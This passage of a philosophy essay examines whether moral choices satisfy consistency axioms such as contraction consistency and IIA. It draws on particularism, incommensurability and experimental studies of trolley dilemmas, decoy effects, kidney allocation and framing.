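where K is the number of treatments on the list. Removing a treatment from stock does not change the scores of the others. She always chooses the available treatment with the highest score, so she satisfies both contraction and expansion consistency.

If she compares treatments only with what is in stock, the scores can change with the menu. In the simplest example given by Koch and colleagues, there are three lotteries, each with three equally likely results. Here they can stand for health scores after three treatments:

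| Treatment | Possible scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

If the results are independent and the physician chooses whichever of two treatments is more likely to do better, her choices form a cycle, although the averages are equal. A does better than B in five of the nine combinations, B does better than C in five, and C does better than A in five.

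Koch and colleagues also state when choices from pairs are certain to be transitive, whatever the lotteries and however their results are correlated. The utility must have the form

u(d; y₀, y₁) = v(y_d) + h(y₀, y₁), with h(y₀, y₁) = h(y₁, y₀).

The first term depends only on the outcome that occurs. The second can depend on both outcomes but is the same whichever option the physician chooses, so it cancels out when she compares the options. A physician who looks only at the available pair is therefore guaranteed to avoid cycles only if unrealised outcomes do not affect her choice.

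Even with a fixed list, options outside the menu can affect the choice. In another of their examples, treatment A always works and B works half the time. A's score is the probability that a third, unavailable treatment would fail, and B's score is the probability that B works. If the third treatment works a quarter of the time, A beats B by 3/4 to 1/2. If it works three quarters of the time, B beats A by 1/2 to 1/4. For any one list, the physician satisfies contraction consistency, but her choice between A and B changes when the list changes.

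The bystander in Kamm's puzzle cannot use a fixed list, because her verdicts depend on what she can actually do. On a fixed list, hurling the man would have the same score whether or not she could turn the trolley, so it could not be wrong when she can't and permissible when she can.

Koch and colleagues nevertheless show that even the physician with cyclical choices has transitive preferences over a larger set of objects, which include the unrealised outcomes as well as the realised one. "Choosing A when the alternative is B" and "choosing A when the alternative is C" are different objects in this set, as they would be under unrestricted redescription. This answers critics who called counterfactual utility incoherent, but the physician's choices among A, B and C are still cyclical.

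## Objections that there is no fixed ranking to reveal

Broome and his critics disagree about how finely to describe a person's options, but they mostly assume that she can rank them once she has described them. Moral particularists doubt that killing, promising or saving a life has a fixed moral weight from which to construct a ranking. Other philosophers think that with some pairs of options, neither is better and the two are not equally good, which would leave gaps in the ranking.

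### Reasons that change with the case

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, defends holism about reasons in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. On this view, a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. Dancy's first example concerns belief. If something looks red to a person, she normally has a reason to believe that it is red. But if she believes that a drug has swapped the two colours in her vision, the same appearance is a reason to believe that it is blue. He thinks moral reasons behave in the same way. Wiping the sweat from someone's brow is usually a kindness, but a torturer's sweat gives nobody a reason to wipe it off. (The suggestion that civilians' lives weigh less in a war they supported has the same form.)

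Holists distinguish a reason from the conditions under which it counts. If a driver has promised to take a patient to hospital, her promise is a reason to go. The promise would not count if someone had forced her to make it, but the absence of force is not a further reason to go. Dancy calls this absence an enabling condition. Other conditions can cancel a reason, strengthen it or weaken it.

### A killing and a letting die

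The philosopher James Rachels compared two men who each stand to inherit money if a six-year-old cousin dies. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but the boy slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches, ready to push him back under if necessary. Rachels judged the two men equally bad and concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected that this kind of argument assumes that if a factor matters at all, it makes a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Kagan traced this to a further assumption, that an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions from its features. If Smith and Jones are equally bad and differ only in that one kills and the other lets die, then killing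 contributes nothing extra in their case or, if contributions are fixed, in any other.

Kagan replied that another pair of cases may give the opposite result. Philippa Foot described such a pair, in which rescuers are hurrying to save five people from drowning. In one version they drive past a man they could have saved, and he dies. In the other he is lying on a narrow road, and they can reach the five only by driving over him. Most people think the rescuers may drive past him but not over him. The motive, the death and the lives saved are the same in both versions, so killing seems to contribute a great deal here. Kagan also asked why the contributions should add up rather than, say, multiply.

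The following invented scores fit both pairs, leaving aside the value of saving the five.

| Purpose | Kills | Lets die |
|---|---|---|
| To inherit money | −10 | −10 |
| To reach the five | −8 | 0 |

If the features simply added up, the gap between the columns would be the same in both rows. Let M be 1 if the motive is greed and 0 if it is rescue, and let K be 1 for killing and 0 for letting die. Then

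score = −10M − 8K + 8MK.

The last term depends on both features together, so killing makes an act worse by 8 when the motive is rescue but makes no difference when the motive is greed.

Under Kamm's principle of contextual interaction, "a property can behave differently in one context than in another" (quoted in Norcross 2008, *Off Her Trolley?*). She means that the difference between killing and letting die can itself matter more or less while everything else is equal, not that some other factor outweighs it.

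Kamm still thinks killing is worse in itself than letting die. When we let someone die, he loses only life he would have had with our help. This is also true of some killings, such as when a man is alive only because his blood runs through a volunteer's kidneys, and she has to kill him to free herself. Kamm thinks this property makes a killing less bad. If no property of killing makes letting someone die less bad in the same way, she takes that as evidence that letting die is better in itself.

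Norcross replies that this shows at most that the property matters. Second-degree murder is less serious than first-degree murder because nobody planned it, but it would be odd to ask whether it is better in itself than murder. He also thinks an appeal to context has no force until someone explains why a distinction matters in one case and not in another. In Rachels's example, Smith and Jones are both in bathrooms, but it would be ridiculous to limit his conclusion to bathrooms.

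These two pairs have a plausible explanation. People who let someone die usually have an excuse, such as being in danger themselves or having others to save. The rescuers had five others to save. Jones only had to lift the child's head out of the water, so he had no excuse that Smith lacked.

### A ranking without a sum

Kagan and Kamm give good reasons to doubt that features contribute separately, but contraction and expansion consistency apply to whole options and do not require separate contributions. A holist can score each option by considering all its features together, as in the table, and always choose the available option with the highest score. Her ranking is then complete and transitive, and her choices satisfy both conditions.

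She can satisfy the other axioms too. If she ranks risky options by their probability-weighted average score, she obeys independence, which restricts only how she combines possible outcomes and leaves her free to combine the features of a single outcome as she likes. If she chooses with probabilities proportional to some positive weight that rises with the score, she obeys Luce's rule. Harsanyi's theorem is more demanding because it adds up people's utilities. A holist who thinks the importance of Ann's recovery depends on how Bob fares would have to reject one of its assumptions.

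Holism allows an unchosen option to be an enabling condition. In Kamm's trolley puzzle, a holist could say that the possibility of turning the trolley enables the five lives to justify hurling the man. But Pummer and Graham try to explain this same claim, and it needs the same defence whether or not holism is true, because someone could be a holist about everything else and still hold that unchosen options never matter.

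### Whether anyone could write the ranking down

Particularists can still deny that any finite set of principles captures what matters, but holism does not show that they are right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) points out that a principle can include the conditions under which a reason counts. Kant arguably thought that someone's happiness counts in favour of an act when the moral law permits the act and counts for nothing otherwise. On that view, a fixed rule determines when happiness is a reason.

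Richard Holton holds that for every moral truth there is a principle that explains it, but that no finite set of principles explains them all. On his account, an act is wrong if it is a lie "and that's it", meaning that no other principle supersedes the one against lying. Defenders of principles reply that experienced people judge unfamiliar cases well, which would be hard to explain if the relevant considerations had no finite pattern. Dancy compares this skill to knowing how to use the word "and", which people can do even though the word has no single core meaning. The defenders' reply has some force, but it does not show that a complete list of principles exists, because a skill that works in most new cases could still fail in very strange ones.

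The philosopher Selim Berker raises a different problem for particularists, who say that a reason "counts in favour" of an act. He argues that if no finite rule leads from the reasons in a case to a verdict, it is unclear what "counts in favour" means.

The outcome of this dispute matters little for the axioms. Most people on both sides agree that two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. Each complete description of a case therefore has only one verdict, even if the full list of descriptions and verdicts is endless and explains nothing. Philosophers generally refuse to call such a list a principle, but a ranking, in the sense the axioms use, need not explain anything or be short. Whether the verdicts satisfy contraction consistency does not depend on whether they can be stated more briefly.

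If a person's ranking has no short statement, it is hard to learn from a limited number of answers. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people whose moral preferences a computer had to infer from choices between pairs. In some simulations the people let features interact, but the computer assumed that each feature had a fixed weight. When the computer's assumptions were far from the truth, choosing each question based on earlier answers worked about as well as asking questions at random. An observer who wrongly assumes fixed weights could mistake a consistent holist for someone who answers erratically.

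### Neither better, worse nor equal

A ranking may be complete even if nobody can write it down. But Joseph Raz, Ruth Chang and others have defended the small-improvement argument, whose conclusion is that some rankings are incomplete. Raz's example is a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, but the argument also applies to choices about rescue.

Suppose the coastguard dispatcher can save five adults in the north boat or three children in the south boat, and thinks neither rescue is better. She then learns that a medical kit on the helicopter would also save a frostbitten finger in the north boat. She might accept three claims:

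1. Saving the five adults is neither better nor worse than saving the three children.
2. Saving the five adults and the finger is better than saving the five adults.
3. Saving the five adults and the finger is not better than saving the three children.

If the original rescues were equally good, the second claim and transitivity would imply that saving the adults and the finger is better than saving the children. This contradicts the third claim, so the original rescues are not equally good. Since neither is better, neither is at least as good as the other, and completeness fails.

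The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out several replies. The rescues may have a definite order that the dispatcher doesn't know enough to see. Or "better" may be vague, as "bald" is. Broome and others think that one rescue is better than, worse than or exactly as good as the other, but that it is indeterminate which. The vagueness reply is hard to rule out, because people would be just as reluctant to let a finger decide between the rescues if the comparison were vague.

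Chang agrees that none of the three relations holds but thinks the options are still comparable, and calls them "on a par". Her argument uses Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, starting with Michelangelo and ending with one who is clearly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him. Chang thinks that a small difference in one respect cannot make two such different artists incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

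Chang argues in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* (2005) that the difference between incomparability and parity matters because a choice between incomparable options plausibly has no justification, whereas a person may rationally choose either of two options that are on a par. Options on a par still violate completeness, because neither ranks at least as high as the other in the sense the axiom requires.

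### Choosing with gaps in the ranking

One way to represent the dispatcher's position is to let a child's life count for anywhere from one to three adult lives, without settling on a figure. One rescue is better than another only if it scores higher at every weight in that range. The table shows the scores at the lowest and highest weights, with an invented value of 0.01 for the finger.

| Rescue | A child counts as 1 | A child counts as 3 |
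|---|---|---|
| Five adults | 5 | 5 |
| Five adults and a finger | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Three children | 3 | 9 |
| Three adults and one child | 4 | 6 |

She could follow Sen's rule of choosing a maximal option, which permits any rescue that no available alternative beats. If her only options are to save the five adults or the three children, both are permissible. If she can also save the adults and the finger, saving the adults alone is no longer permissible, but saving the children still is. This violates expansion consistency, but contraction consistency holds for the same reason as with Muñoz's two scores.

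A stricter rule would allow only rescues that score highest at some weight. Suppose she can reach the five adults, the three children, or a mixed boat with three adults and one child. The mixed boat never scores highest, because the adults score higher if a child counts for less than two adults, and the children score higher if a child counts for more than one and a half. Yet neither of the other rescues beats it at every weight, so the first rule would allow it. The stricter rule also satisfies contraction consistency and violates expansion consistency.

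She could avoid the violation by picking one weight and keeping to it. Her choices would then follow a complete ranking, but part of that ranking would be arbitrary. An observer who inferred from her choices that she considers a child's life exactly twice as important as an adult's would be wrong.

The two more permissive rules leave her open to mild exploitation. Suppose she is about to save the five adults and the finger. A colleague suggests going south for the children instead, and she agrees. He then unloads the medical kit and suggests going north after all. Both rules permit saving the adults when the only alternative is saving the children, so she may agree again. The five adults survive, but one of them needlessly loses a finger.

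Unlike the money pump against cyclic preferences, this works only if she cooperates, because she never prefers the option he suggests. She can protect herself by refusing anything worse than an option she has already given up. But her choice between the adults and the children then depends on an earlier option that she no longer has.

### Letting a coin decide between patients

An experimenter who makes people choose between two patients will record a choice even from someone who cannot rank them. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) compared people who had to choose with people who could decline, to find out how to interpret indecision when computer systems learn from people's moral choices.

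Participants recruited online decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They knew each patient's age, number of dependent children and alcohol consumption, and that the other patient would probably die within a year. In the first study, everyone answered the same 15 questions. One group of 60 had to name a patient, while a group of 62 could instead "flip a coin". Adding up the answers to all 15 questions gives these totals:

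| Group | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 751 | 149 | – |
| Could flip a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |

Suppose people flipped a coin only when they thought the patients equally good, and that people who think so pick at random when they have to choose. Dividing the coin flips equally between the patients should then reproduce the answers of the group that had to choose. It gives the more popular patient 77 per cent of the total, compared with 83 per cent in that group. Leaving the flips out gives 89 per cent. McElfresh and colleagues found that both figures differed from 83 per cent by a statistically significant amount, although their test counted answers rather than people, and each person gave 15 answers.

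Letting people flip a coin changed the odds of choosing one patient over the other from about 5 to 1 to about 8 to 1, contrary to Luce's rule. But on all 15 questions, each patient's share was lower when the coin was available, as regularity requires. The results therefore do not show that anyone's preference between the patients reversed.

These results are harder to reconcile with independence. On one question about which of two patients should get a kidney, 54 of the 60 people who had to choose picked the same patient. When they could also flip a coin, 22 of 62 people in a second group picked that patient, 5 picked the other and 35 flipped. If people who think the patients equal pick at random, about half of those in the first group should have picked the less popular patient. Only six people did, so at most about 12 (20 per cent) thought the patients equal, yet 56 per cent of the second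 group flipped the coin. Assuming the groups were similar, roughly a third of people preferred one patient to the other but preferred a coin toss to both. Independence implies that if giving the kidney to the first patient is better than giving it to the second, it is also better than giving each a half chance. Someone can reject that conclusion if they value the toss itself, perhaps because they prefer equal treatment or want to avoid responsibility.

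In the second study, McElfresh and colleagues tested five explanations of when a person would flip the coin. They had each participant compare 40 randomly generated pairs of patients, and they modelled each patient's utility as a weighted sum of the patient's features, with fixed weights. After they excluded participants who failed attention checks or never flipped, 106 people remained in the group that could flip a coin.

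| Flips when | People whose answers it fitted best |
|---|---|
| The patients have similar utilities | 29 |
| Both patients have high utilities | 22 |
| The patients have very different utilities | 11 |
| Both patients have low utilities | 8 |
| Neither patient is better in every respect | 0 |

A neural network used as a benchmark fitted 30 of the 36 people best, and simpler models fitted the other six best. The network can represent the interactions that holists expect, but its better fit is weak evidence for holism because it had only 20 answers from each person to learn from and often predicted the remaining 20 badly.

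The last explanation in the table is the closest to incomparability. Its failure counts against the idea that people flip whenever each patient has some advantage, but it does not rule out the dispatcher's kind of gap. She can rank many pairs in which each side has some advantage, because a large enough advantage on one side decides the ranking at every weight she considers reasonable. None of the five explanations allowed for a range of weights.

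McElfresh and colleagues also describe a choice between two patients who need a kidney and differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other four. When participants had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the patient who drank less, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could. Incomparability cannot explain this preference, because there is nothing to weigh against the extra drink. Many participants apparently thought the extra drink was a good enough reason to choose between the patients if they had to, but not to deny one of them an equal chance of living.

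## Experiments that add or change a third option

When people choosing between two kidney patients could also flip a coin, support for both patients fell. This could have happened without anyone changing their mind about which patient they preferred. Other experimenters have looked for cases where people do change their minds, by adding a third option or replacing one third option with another, and comparing the answers about the first two.

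### Attraction, similarity and compromise

Suppose a hurricane has hit a small town and an official must choose a rescue plan. Plan A has a 40 per cent chance of saving 25 people, and plan B has a 30 per cent chance of saving 33. The plans save almost the same number on average (10 and 9.9), so the choice depends on how the official weighs a better chance against more lives. In *Ethical choice reversals*, Hao and Lewis (2024) gave students this choice with a third plan added. The first added plan in the table is theirs, and the other two are invented.

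| Third plan | How it compares | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 40% chance of saving 22 | Worse than A, but not worse than B in every respect | Attraction: A gains support |
| 41% chance of saving 24 | Very like A, slightly better in one respect and worse in the other | Similarity: A loses more support than B |
| 50% chance of saving 20 | Makes A the middle option | Compromise: A gains relative to B |

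Researchers have found attraction effects in choices between consumer goods, gambles and political candidates, and Hao and Lewis cite studies that found them in monkeys and slime moulds.

All three effects violate Luce's rule. As with the coastguard dispatchers, fixed rankings can explain a similarity effect but not an attraction effect, ties aside. The compromise effect is also hard to explain with fixed rankings. People who most like the plan with a 50 per cent chance should mostly prefer A to B, so adding that plan should take more supporters from A than from B.

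### Pushing, switching or doing nothing

Shallow and colleagues combined the switch and footbridge cases into a single dilemma. Doing nothing lets five people die, pushing a man in front of the trolley kills only him, and switching the trolley kills two or four people, depending on the version. Each of the 168 students saw one of five sets of options and rated every option in it from −3 (disapprove) to +3 (approve), with no zero.

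| Options on the menu | Students | Push | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, nothing | 43 | −0.70 | – | 0.19 |
| Switch (2 die), nothing | 42 | – | 1.07 | −0.40 |
| Switch (4 die), nothing | 19 | – | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Push, switch (2 die), nothing | 43 | −1.33 | −0.95 | 0.23 |
| Push, switch (4 die), nothing | 21 | −0.24 | −0.57 | −0.86 |

Students rated pushing lower when switching killed two people than when it killed four, and they rated doing nothing higher. Both differences are statistically significant. Shallow and colleagues call this a similarity effect: switching that kills two is closer to pushing and lowers its rating, while switching that kills four is closer to doing nothing. They found no compromise effect, since approval of switching, the middle option, fell on both larger menus. The results fit neither of two other explanations. If extra options made people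 think more about the number of deaths, pushing should have gained approval on both larger menus, because it kills the fewest. If pushing is simply forbidden, its rating should have stayed the same.

The article says that the usual order of pushing and doing nothing reversed when switching killed two. But the reported means show the reversal on the menu where switching killed four, with pushing averaging −0.24 and doing nothing −0.86. An erratum corrected some significance levels but did not mention this discrepancy. The reversal is also weak evidence because only 21 students saw that menu, of whom eight approved of pushing and seven approved of doing nothing.

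Adding a switch option also may not have changed the rating of pushing at all. The rating differed between the two larger menus, but judging by the reported standard errors, neither rating clearly differed from the one given when the only options were pushing and doing nothing.

In the same data, approval of switching and of doing nothing shifted more. When switching killed two and the only alternative was doing nothing, 79 per cent approved of switching and 43 per cent of doing nothing. When pushing was also possible, 23 per cent approved of switching and 74 per cent of doing nothing. The option of pushing makes killing two seem wasteful, as an empty side track makes killing one person seem wasteful. However, almost everyone would take the empty track, whereas only 12 per cent of these students approved of pushing. For most of them, an option they rejected seems to have counted against switching.

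Even this does not prove that anyone violated IIA, because the students gave ratings and each rated only one menu. A rating can properly depend on the alternatives. *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, by Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues, describes an experiment about two ways to save two people from a missile. The first plan would certainly kill a bystander, and the second had a 25 per cent chance of killing four. People who saw only one plan were about equally confident in it whichever it was, but people who had to choose between them preferred the second, which spread the risk. Nelkin and colleagues see no contradiction in being very confident that the first plan should go ahead if the alternative is inaction, and equally confident that the second should go ahead if both are possible.

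A person violates IIA only if she changes her ranking of two options. At least 36 per cent of the students must have approved of switching but not of doing nothing on the smaller menu, and at least 51 per cent must have approved of doing nothing but not of switching on the larger one. Because these shares add up to less than 100 per cent, the approval figures alone do not rule out two groups of students, each with a fixed ranking, although so large a swing makes that explanation strained.

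Shallow and colleagues also mention an experiment by Huebner and Hauser in which people chose an action instead of rating it. Some could switch the trolley to a side track with one person on it, while others had two such tracks to choose from. Fewer people acted when there were two. Shallow and colleagues suggest a similarity effect, but that would only divide the people willing to act between the two tracks. If fewer people used either track, more did nothing, which violates regularity. The second track may have discouraged people from acting because they would have had to decide which of two people to kill.

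### Testing Unger's claim

Unger claimed, based on informal responses, that most people approve of sending the heavy skater into the trolley's path once they also have two deadlier ways to intervene. Alex Wiegmann and Karina Meyer tested this claim in *When killing the heavy man seems right*.

Wiegmann and Meyer first used Unger's own text. When the only alternative was doing nothing, 83 per cent chose to send the skater, which left little objection for extra options to reduce. Among people with four options who chose either the skater or doing nothing, 91 per cent chose the skater, and the difference was not significant. Wiegmann and Meyer suspected that Unger's wording, which spells out how many lives each option saves and takes, had favoured intervention from the start.

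High approval in two-option cases may not be unique to Unger's text. *To push or not to push* (Weijers, 2015), a separate test of extra options, found that 41.8 per cent of people given two options called pushing a very large man permissible. This was more than double the proportion in other published studies, and Weijers could not explain the difference.

Wiegmann and Meyer wrote a new dilemma for their second experiment. A runaway train will kill nine railway workers unless Carl, who works in the control centre, pushes a heavy worker off a bridge. On the larger menu, Carl can also save the nine in four other ways, which kill two, three, four or five people. The third experiment used the same dilemma, but each person saw both menus, in either order. The table shows how many people gave each answer in each experiment. In the first experiment, "push" means sending the skater.

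| Experiment and menu | Push | Do nothing | Another option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: two options | 70 | 14 | – |
| 1: four options | 60 | 6 | 14 |
| 2: two options | 46 | 36 | – |
| 2: six options | 45 | 15 | 26 |
| 3: two options, seen first | 25 | 60 | – |
| 3: six options, seen second by the same people | 40 | 32 | 13 |
| 3: six options, seen first | 60 | 12 | 12 |
| 3: two options, seen second by the same people | 62 | 22 | – |

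The second experiment supported Unger. Among people who chose either pushing or doing nothing, 75 per cent chose pushing when there were six options, compared with 56 per cent when there were two. But the share of all participants who chose pushing fell slightly, from 56 to 52 per cent. The new options mainly reduced the share who chose to do nothing. This breaks Luce's rule, but it could happen without anyone changing their mind about whether pushing is better than doing nothing. For example, someone who ranks switching to a side track first, doing nothing second and pushing last would do nothing when given the two options and switch when given all six.

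The third experiment produced a much stronger result. Among people seeing their first menu, the share who favoured pushing rose from 29 per cent with two options to 71 per cent with six, which violates regularity. Of the 85 people who saw the smaller menu first, 25 endorsed pushing on that menu and 40 chose pushing from the larger one. So at least 15 of them did not endorse pushing when the alternative was doing nothing, but chose it from a larger menu that still included doing nothing. This looks like a clear violation of contraction consistency within individuals.

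However, the third experiment changed the question as well as the menu. With two options, Wiegmann and Meyer asked whether Carl should push the man, yes or no. With six, they asked which option he should choose. Someone who thinks pushing is permissible but not required could answer no to the first question and still pick pushing in reply to the second. The second experiment had asked which option Carl should choose on both menus. There, 56 per cent favoured pushing on the smaller menu, and the larger menu produced no rise in that share. The evidence that extra options persuade people to favour pushing is therefore weaker than the third experiment suggests.

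People's first answers also influenced their second. Of those who chose from two options after seeing six, 74 per cent endorsed pushing, compared with 29 per cent of those who saw the two options first. People who started with two options were less likely to choose pushing from six, though many did. This partly fits Unger's report that people who see such cases together judge the act the same way in both.

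The extra options change several things at once. Wiegmann and Meyer suggest that the different death tolls draw attention to numbers, that a long list of options encourages deliberation, and that most options on the larger menu involve intervening, which makes intervention seem expected. Their experiments do not separate these explanations.

In *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options*, Wiegmann, Meyer and the philosopher Joachim Horvath later tested whether experts resist the effect. Adding options raised the ratings of pushing, and expert moral philosophers were no less susceptible than lay people. This makes unfamiliarity with trolley dilemmas a less likely explanation. But a higher rating for pushing does not by itself show that anyone came to rank it above doing nothing.

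In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann describe a later preregistered study of philosophers and lay people that included one scenario with a decoy. The decoy's effect was significant in both groups only on a one-sided test, which is more lenient, so it is much weaker evidence than the results with Unger's kind of menu, where some people choose the added options.

### Moving a decoy from one option to the other

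Hao and Lewis had each participant choose twice from three options. A and B stayed the same, but the third option was a decoy that was worse than A on one occasion and worse than B on the other. If A and B are the two rescue plans above, the decoys might be a 40 per cent chance of saving 22 people (worse than A) and a 25 per cent chance of saving 33 (worse than B). This design keeps the number of options constant, unlike a comparison between menus of two and six, and it shows what individuals do, which comparisons between different groups hide.

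They call the option that beats the decoy the target and the other one the competitor. Someone who picks A beside A's decoy and B beside B's decoy has chosen the target both times, which is a target reversal. Someone who does the opposite has made a competitor reversal. Their main measure is

target share = target reversals / (target reversals + competitor reversals).

A single target reversal does not violate the axioms. If a person may choose A from the first menu and B from the second, contraction consistency implies that she may choose either when A and B are the only options. She must then regard them as equally good, which is plausible when the plans save almost the same number on average. But if decoys had no influence, indifferent or careless people should reverse equally often in each direction, and the target share should be about 0.5.

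In the first experiment, 51 students at the University of Michigan chose between rescue plans. Another 150 chose between money gambles with the same numbers, such as a 40 per cent chance of $25. The gambles part replicated a 1991 study by the psychologist Douglas Wedell. The control decoy was worse than both A and B, so it favoured neither.

| Decoy | Wedell's gambles | Gambles, replication | Rescue plans |
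|---|---|---|---|
| Worse than the target in one respect | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Worse than the target in both respects | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Control | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.33 |

The decoys worked at least as well with lives as with money, although Hao and Lewis ran the two experiments at different times and did not randomly assign students to them. Most choices stayed the same when the decoy moved. It is unclear how often people reversed their choices, because the published figures conflict. One table shows target reversals in 11 to 14 per cent of rescue pairs with effective decoys and in 17 to 23 per cent of gamble pairs, but the averages given elsewhere are 20 per cent for rescue and 15 per cent for gambles. If the table is right, the share of 0.76 comes from only 21 reversals, 16 of them towards the target.

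Some students may have treated the plans as gambles and overlooked the people in them. Hao and Lewis therefore ran two further experiments with a wider range of moral choices, many with non-numerical features. To build the decoys, they first had 57 students compare pairs of features, such as two different motives for a theft, and kept the pairs that more than half of the students ranked in the same order.

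The second experiment had 475 participants, recruited online, who saw each scenario on two successive days with the decoy moved. The third had 456, who saw both versions in one session, mixed with unrelated questions. These are the target shares for decoys worse in one respect:

| Choice | Trade-off | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue plan | Number saved against chance of success | 0.59 | 0.70 |
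| Pedestrian hit by an out-of-control car | Severity of injury against its probability | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Emergency delivery of medicine | Speed against pollution | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Prisoner to release | Motive against risk of reoffending | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Prisoner to release | Motive against age of victim | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Laptop to buy | Price against treatment of workers | 0.43 | 0.93 |
| Boots to buy | Price against treatment of workers | 0.24 | 0.82 |

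The rescue plans again showed an attraction effect, though a smaller one than in the first experiment. With decoys worse in both respects, the share for the rescue plans was 0.61 in the second experiment and 0.51 in the third. The pooled figures for the scenarios that stayed the same between the two experiments are unreliable. The raw pooled share for the car scenario is 0.57, which is lower than the share in either experiment and so cannot be a simple pooling of the two.

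The laptop and boots results changed the most. Hao and Lewis think the prices in the second experiment were too close together, so people decided mainly by how the workers were treated. They widened the price differences for the third experiment, and the expected effect appeared. But their explanation does not account for the share of 0.24, which means that moving the decoy mostly drove people away from the target. A strong preference for one option should make reversals rare, but it should not make them favour the competitor.

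In the third experiment, people chose the same option both times in about 80 per cent of pairs. When the decoy was worse in one respect, 10 per cent of pairs were target reversals and 5 per cent were competitor reversals. If carelessness and indifference produce both kinds equally often, the decoys account for the difference, about one pair in twenty. In the second experiment, the gap was 7 percentage points for decoys worse in one respect, but there was no gap for decoys worse in both, with 23 per cent of pairs reversing in each direction. Telling some participants in the third experiment that a menu might contain an option worse than another made no difference.

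The design has no menu with only A and B, so it tests regularity indirectly. A and B can have at most 100 per cent between them when they are the only options. Under regularity, adding a decoy can never raise an option's share, so A's share beside A's decoy plus B's share beside B's decoy cannot exceed 100 per cent either. For decoys worse in one respect, the reported rates put this sum between 100 and 107 per cent in the second experiment and between 98 and 105 per cent in the third. The sums are ranges because the rates do not show what people who chose a decoy once chose the other time. The decoys clearly affected some choices, but these totals don't establish a violation of regularity.

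Moral features create a further difficulty because people can rank them differently. Hao and Lewis assumed that robbing someone to help a sick child is more excusable than doing it to help a sick parent. A participant who thinks the opposite will see the supposed decoy as better than the target, and may choose it without being inconsistent. Hao and Lewis simulated 500 participants with rankings taken from the 57 students, and the simulation accounted for part of the variation between scenarios. In another scenario, about which hurricane survivor to rescue given their ages and chances, more than 40 per cent of participants chose the decoy, so Hao and Lewis left it out of the main analysis. The rescue plans avoid this problem, since hardly anyone thinks it better to save fewer people with the same probability.

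### When every option does harm

Berman and Kupor (2020), in *Moral choice when harming is unavoidable*, compared choices from menus that included a harmless option with choices from menus that did not.

In one trolley experiment, 481 participants read that a trolley was about to kill 11 people. One group could do nothing or push one person to save three, and 25.5 per cent pushed. A second group could push one person to save two or push two people to save five, and 59.3 per cent pushed two. In both groups, killing one more person saved three more lives. A third group could push one person to save three or push two to save five. Killing the second person saved only two more lives, yet 38.6 per cent pushed two.

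The same thing happened when 371 people imagined being a doctor. Only 28.6 per cent would take one dying child off life support to save $60,000 for cancer research. When the choice was between taking one child off to save $800 and taking two off to save $50,000, 69.9 per cent chose two. The second death saved an extra $49,200, which is less than the $60,000 that most of the first group would not take one child off life support to save.

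These results are hard to reconcile with the view that each killing counts equally against an act. They do not violate IIA, because no pair of options appears together on more than one menu. The two life-support menus have no option in common. In the trolley experiment, pushing one person to save three appears on two menus, but with a different alternative each time.

A fixed ranking can produce the majority answers in the first two groups. Suppose a person scores each option by adding one point for each life saved, subtracting one for each person killed, and subtracting four more if she kills anyone at all.

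| Option | Score |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Push two, save five | −1 |
| Push one, save three | −2 |
| Push one, save two | −3 |

A person might refuse to push anyone when doing nothing is an option, but push two people whenever she has to push someone. Her choices satisfy both consistency conditions because she cares most about whether she kills at all. Berman and Kupor similarly suggest that people who must break a moral principle anyway want the violation to achieve enough to be worth it.

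They also tested people who claimed to hold an absolute principle. Of 396 participants, 76 per cent said that no benefit could justify cutting down tropical rainforest. Everyone then answered two questions about whether to destroy one more acre for four more water-treatment plants. Among those with the absolute principle, 42 per cent agreed when they could have spared the forest entirely, and 67 per cent agreed when some of it would be cut down anyway. The others answered almost the same way both times. Testing IIA would require offering the harmless option and both harmful ones together and then removing one, which none of Berman and Kupor's experiments did.

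## Experiments that change the wording, the question or the point of view

Some experimenters add decoys or other options. Others keep the options the same but change how they describe them, how they ask about them, or whose place they ask people to imagine being in. Changing the description tests description invariance, and changing how the question is asked tests procedure invariance. Changing the point of view is harder to classify because it can change what is at stake for the person answering.

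### Lives saved and lives lost

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) reprints the best-known test of wording, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. In it, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One group of participants chose between programme A, which would save 200 people, and programme B, which had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group read that 400 people would die under programme C, while programme D had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. C and D are A and B in different words, yet 72 per cent of the first group favoured A and only 22 per cent of the second favoured C.

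If the two groups were alike, at least 50 per cent of people would favour the certain programme under the first wording and the gamble under the second. The share whose answer depends on the wording could be as high as 94 per cent if some people also switched in the opposite direction. Comparing separate groups cannot narrow this range. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore argue, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, that experimenters need to show the same people both wordings.

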